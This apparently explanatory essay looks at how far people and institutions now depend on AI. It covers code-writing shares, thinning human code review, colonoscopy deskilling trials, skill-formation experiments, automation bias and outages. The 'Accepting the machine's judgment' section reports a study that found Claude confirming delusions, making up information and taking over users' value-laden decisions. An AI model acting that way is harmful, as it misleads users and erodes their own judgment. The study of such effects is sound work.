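Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in October 2024 that AI generated more than a quarter of the company's new code, and by April 2025 he said the share was above 30 percent. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* (2026) that its Claude models wrote over 80 percent of the code it merged in May 2026, up from a few percent before February 2025.

Both companies sell AI, and their figures measure code rather than decisions. An engineer who plans a feature in detail and has a model write the code delegates far fewer decisions than one who asks for a better search page and accepts whatever comes back. In September 2026, Anthropic published a measure closer to decisions, an estimate of how much of its AI research Claude "leads" under human supervision. The share, as rated by Anthropic's own models, rose from under 1 percent in February to 26 percent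 in August. A rise that steep is probably real, but the exact share depends on what the models counted as leading.

AI companies are also unusual, so one company's habits are weak evidence of everyone else's. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, produces 4.5 percent of all public commits (saved changes) on GitHub, the largest site for sharing code. Programmers use other AI tools too, so AI's total share is higher.

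Ordinary users have also delegated more, though not steadily. eWeek's *Anthropic's AI Usage Study* describes a September 2025 report in which more users trusted Claude to complete entire tasks. In Anthropic's next report, covering November, conversations in which people worked through a task with Claude again slightly outnumbered those in which they handed it over.

Inside Anthropic, human review of code has become the bottleneck, as The Next Web reports. Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, explains why:

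overall speedup = 1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p ÷ s)

Here p is the share of the work that gets faster, and s is how many times faster it gets. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a team spends 60 percent of its time writing code and 40 percent reviewing it. If AI makes the writing ten times as fast, the whole job becomes only about 2.2 times as fast. Even if the writing were instant, the job would be only 2.5 times as fast. The team could then speed up further only by spending less time on review, so successfully delegating one task creates pressure to delegate the checking too.

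### Whether people still check the work

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers at a software company and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which colleagues normally review before anyone merges it. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year.

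The company reached its goal in the tenth month. He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after starting to use AI, relative to colleagues whose AI use did not change in the same months. By their main estimate, AI use had multiplied output by about 1.5, and the rest of the doubling came from changes across the whole company. Developers chose when to start and how much to use AI, so the size of the effect is uncertain. The changes in review are easier to see:

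| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a written human comment | 39% | 21% |
| Pull requests with an AI review | 19% | 84% |

The company was handling 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025, with only 1.5 times as many reviewers. The number of pull requests without any human review grew about ninefold (3.1 × 32 ÷ 11), while the number with a written human comment rose by about two thirds. People therefore did more careful reviewing than before, but it covered a smaller share of the company's output.

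About half of all pull requests received a human approval without a comment, both before and after. The records look the same whether the reviewer read the code closely and found nothing wrong or just clicked a button.

He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality. Developers did not have to undo a larger share of changes, and they were no more likely to follow AI-written code with a bug fix than with a new feature. These measures miss hidden defects and code that will be hard to maintain, so AI reviewers may be catching what people used to catch, or unnoticed faults may be accumulating. The company also set no limit on what developers could spend on AI tools, so other companies may see smaller changes.

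Evidence from elsewhere is mixed. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites one study in which many AI-written pull requests received no review. It also cites a study of 278,790 review conversations, in which people went through 11.8 percent more rounds of review for AI-written code than for human-written code. A study by He and colleagues found no such increase. In a survey for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), developers who had adopted AI review reported about as much difficulty keeping up as those who hadn't. One company, StrongDM, has instructed its AI agents that people must not review the code.

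Kaczynski expected people to lose control partly because society's systems would become too complex for them. There is less evidence on this step, but the company's code grew from about 4 million lines to 6.5 million between 2024 and 2026. In an earlier study of open-source projects, He and other colleagues found that adopting the AI coding tool Cursor increased output briefly but made the code more complex for a long time. If that is typical, people who use AI to manage a complex system may be making it more complex.

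### Doctors working without the AI

The best-known evidence of deskilling comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI can examine the video during the procedure and draw a box around anything suspicious. In 2025, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues published a study in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centers that had introduced such a system. The study included only colonoscopies done without AI, 795 in the three months before the system was introduced and 648 in the three months after.

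*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on medical reasoning, reports that the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 percent of patients before exposure to AI and 22.4 percent after. At the earlier rate, they would have found adenomas in about 39 more of the 648 patients seen after exposure. According to HMP Global Learning Network, Budzyń and colleagues concluded that continuous exposure to AI might have "a negative effect on endoscopist behaviour." But the study compared two periods without assigning doctors at random, so a change in the patients or the season could explain some of the fall.

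A Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no such decline. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it, and after they stopped. The researchers counted patients with at least one polyp of 5 millimeters or more. Such polyps are quicker to record than adenomas, which require a laboratory test.

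Seven less experienced doctors found such polyps in 31.9 percent of patients before they had AI, 39.5 percent with it and 36.3 percent afterward. After Pedersen and colleagues adjusted for differences between patients, the last figure was no better or worse than the first. For six experienced doctors, the figures were 28.3, 26.7 and 27.2 percent, so AI did not noticeably help or harm them. The trial also qualifies Kaczynski's premise that machines get better results, since AI improved only the less experienced doctors' results.

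The two studies can both be right, because the Polish doctors were still using AI for some patients when researchers measured their unaided work. A doctor who is used to seeing the AI's box on the screen may look less carefully when it is turned off for a day, then return to looking carefully once the AI is permanently removed. The speed of the Polish decline also suggests a change in attention, since doctors with years of experience are unlikely to forget how to recognize an adenoma within three months.

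The Polish decline corresponds to an odds ratio of 0.69. For Norway's experienced doctors, the odds ratio after giving up AI was 0.93, with a plausible range from 0.76 to 1.12, so they probably did not suffer a lasting loss as large as the Polish one. But doctors who gained nothing from the AI may never have relied on it, in which case they had little to lose by giving it up. The result for the less experienced doctors is less certain, because three of the seven did 25 or fewer colonoscopies after giving up AI.

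Other colonoscopy studies are more reassuring than the Polish one. Okumura and colleagues followed doctors for three years after AI was introduced and found that their detection without it did not decline. A comment in the journal *Endoscopy*, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, welcomed the result. But doctors usually improve with practice, and three years of it could hide some loss of skill from using AI. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) compared only six doctors and found that those who had trained with AI later did better colonoscopies than those who had trained without it.

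### Learning with AI

Beginners who use AI may never acquire the kind of skill that experienced doctors might lose. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, an experiment connected with Anthropic, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 programmers to complete two short tasks using Trio, a set of programming tools none of them had used. A randomly chosen half could use an AI assistant that could write the full solution. Everyone then took a 27-point quiz without AI.

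The AI group scored 4.15 points lower on average and did not finish significantly faster. Shen and Tamkin describe the gap as 17 percent, though 4.15 points out of 27 is closer to 15 percent. The largest gap was on questions about finding errors in code, the skill people most need to check a machine's work. Participants without AI ran into more errors and had to fix them, which is probably how they learned.

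How people used the assistant seems to have mattered more than whether they had one:

| How participants used the AI | People | Minutes | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Started with questions, then had it write the code | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Had it find and fix errors repeatedly | 4 | 31 | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 | 65% |
| Asked for code with explanations | 3 | 24 | 68% |
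| Had it write code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 24 | 86% |

These groups are very small, and participants chose their own approach, so the curious ones might have learned more anyway. People who had the AI write everything finished first but learned little, so an employer who measured only speed would reward that approach.

The pilot studies incidentally measured people's habit of using AI. In the first, 35 percent of the participants who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway. About a quarter still did so after a more explicit warning. They were crowd workers who wanted to finish a paid task, so their AI use may reflect convenience as much as dependence.

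The quiz came right after the tasks, so it doesn't measure what people would remember a month later or how a career of such tasks would affect them. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) tested logic puzzles in three phases, with AI available only in the second. Participants asked for help more often when it cost them less. Those who asked did worse once the help was gone, but this may be partly because weaker puzzle solvers were more likely to ask.

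*When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) covers a longer period, using the records of 10,419 people who practiced on the programming site Codeforces between 2018 and 2025. Codeforces doesn't enforce limits on AI, so a person who used AI to avoid practice and one who used it to practice better could produce the same work there. Yao compared these records with entry to two international contests that ban AI and supervise contestants in person. The patterns suggest that the contests' qualifying rounds exclude people who let AI replace their practice and admit those who use it to support their practice. If so, an exam without AI can detect a loss of skill that doesn't show in everyday work.

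Nobody knows how common such losses are. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) explains that controlled experiments can measure learning only in small groups, while records of AI use cover millions of people but don't measure what they can do without it.

### Accepting the machine's judgment

People can let a machine make decisions for them without losing any of their skills. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of this in 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. They used Claude models to sort the conversations, so no researcher had to read users' messages. They counted cases in which Claude might give users false beliefs, make moral judgments for them, or take over decisions that depend on their values.

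Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, in which Claude confirmed a delusion or made up information, appeared in 0.076 percent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Sharma and colleagues point out that a service with 100 million conversations a day would still have 76,000 such cases. Moderate or severe cases of any kind made up about 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but less than 1 percent of those about software, where people delegate the most.

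Some users relied on Claude for nearly everything, even deciding whether to shower or eat first. Others sent partners and relatives messages that Claude had written, then regretted it. One typical complaint was "it wasn't me." Only 0.018 percent of conversations showed clear signs that a user had acted against their own values in this way, but many people who regret a message would not go back and tell the chatbot.

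Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with a moderate or severe risk of this kind, which helps explain why people would keep delegating. They were much less approving when they had acted on the advice and regretted it. Risky conversations also became more common among those that users rated between late 2024 and late 2025, but this may be because different people were leaving ratings or because users had become more willing to discuss personal problems.

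The study has other limits. It analyzed each conversation separately, so it could not show whether a person's reliance grew over time. Claude's ratings were within one level of human ratings on a four-level scale more than 95 percent of the time, but that is a lenient test. Two of the four authors worked at Anthropic.

Kaczynski expected people to accept machine decisions because they were good. Researchers have also studied automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice even when it is wrong. In a 2023 experiment, 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI system. The least experienced gave the right rating about 80 percent of the time when the suggestion was right and about 20 percent when it was wrong. The most experienced did better when the suggestion was wrong, but they still gave the right rating only 46 percent of the time, compared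 with 82 percent when it was right.

In a 2025 trial in Pakistan, 44 doctors who had taken a course on using AI diagnosed written cases with advice from a language model. Those given some deliberately wrong advice scored about 73 percent, compared with 85 percent for those given only correct advice. The trial had no group without AI, so it doesn't show whether bad advice left doctors worse off than no advice. But the course did not teach them to catch all the model's mistakes, which is worrying for any company that relies on human approval as a safeguard.

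### When the machines stop

On July 19, 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. It withdrew the update within 78 minutes, but technicians had to repair many of the machines one at a time. Hospitals postponed operations, and some airlines wrote boarding passes by hand. Delta canceled about 7,000 flights over five days, largely because its crew-scheduling software fell too far behind to match crews with planes.

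The failure had little to do with AI, but it shows that people can return to manual work more easily for some tasks than for others. An airline can write boarding passes by hand because each is a separate, simple task, but it can't easily reschedule thousands of pilots by hand because each assignment affects many others. People who delegate interdependent decisions would therefore find it especially hard to take them back.

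An early test of dependence on AI came in March 2023, when Italy's data protection authority ordered restrictions on ChatGPT and OpenAI blocked Italian users for about four weeks. The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky first estimated that Italian programmers' output on GitHub fell by about half for two working days, then recovered as people found ways around the block. In a later analysis of more than 36,000 users, they found that less experienced programmers briefly produced more and better work without ChatGPT, while experienced ones did less routine work. The two results are hard to reconcile, and both come from a time when AI wrote a small part of most programmers' code.

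Later interruptions have been short. ChatGPT was partly down for more than ten hours on June 10, 2025, and many users could switch to a competitor. Switching was harder on November 18, when a fault at Cloudflare, a company that handles traffic for many websites, disrupted both ChatGPT and Claude because they both depended on it.

Companies have also withdrawn models on purpose. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, some users said they had lost a friend, and OpenAI restored the old model for paying customers within days. It removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT again in February 2026. These users missed a particular personality, since the newer model could do the same work. The coding company Windsurf had a more practical problem in June 2025, when Anthropic cut most of Windsurf's direct access to Claude with less than a week's notice. Windsurf promoted Google's Gemini instead and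 let customers connect their own Claude accounts.

The company that He and colleagues studied stopped using Cursor in February 2026, after most of its developers had moved to Claude Code, and the company's output kept rising. Like Windsurf's customers, it could manage without one supplier, but neither example is evidence of whether a company could manage without any AI.

### Habits and institutions

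Most of these studies measure individuals. A person who habitually asks Claude what to eat may find the habit hard to break, but can still eat without Claude. An institution can depend on AI because of what it has built with AI, even if none of its members are dependent. Suppose the company switched off its AI tools and every developer still had all their skill. They might each go back to about 21 pull requests a month, the average in early 2025, instead of 44. But they would also have to maintain over a thousand collections of code, about twice as many as in 2024, including many changes that no colleague had reviewed.

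Conversely, many employees might rely heavily on AI while their employer keeps enough trained staff and manual procedures to work without it. Surveys of how often people use AI are therefore poor evidence of whether a hospital or a bank could switch it off.

The dependence argument still lacks a good measurement of that effect on a whole institution. Outages are too short to measure it, because people can postpone work for a day and service often returns before anyone has to relearn anything. A better test would be to switch off the AI for weeks and record what the staff could still do, how fast they recovered and which decisions they could no longer make. Pedersen and colleagues did something like this with 13 doctors on one task.
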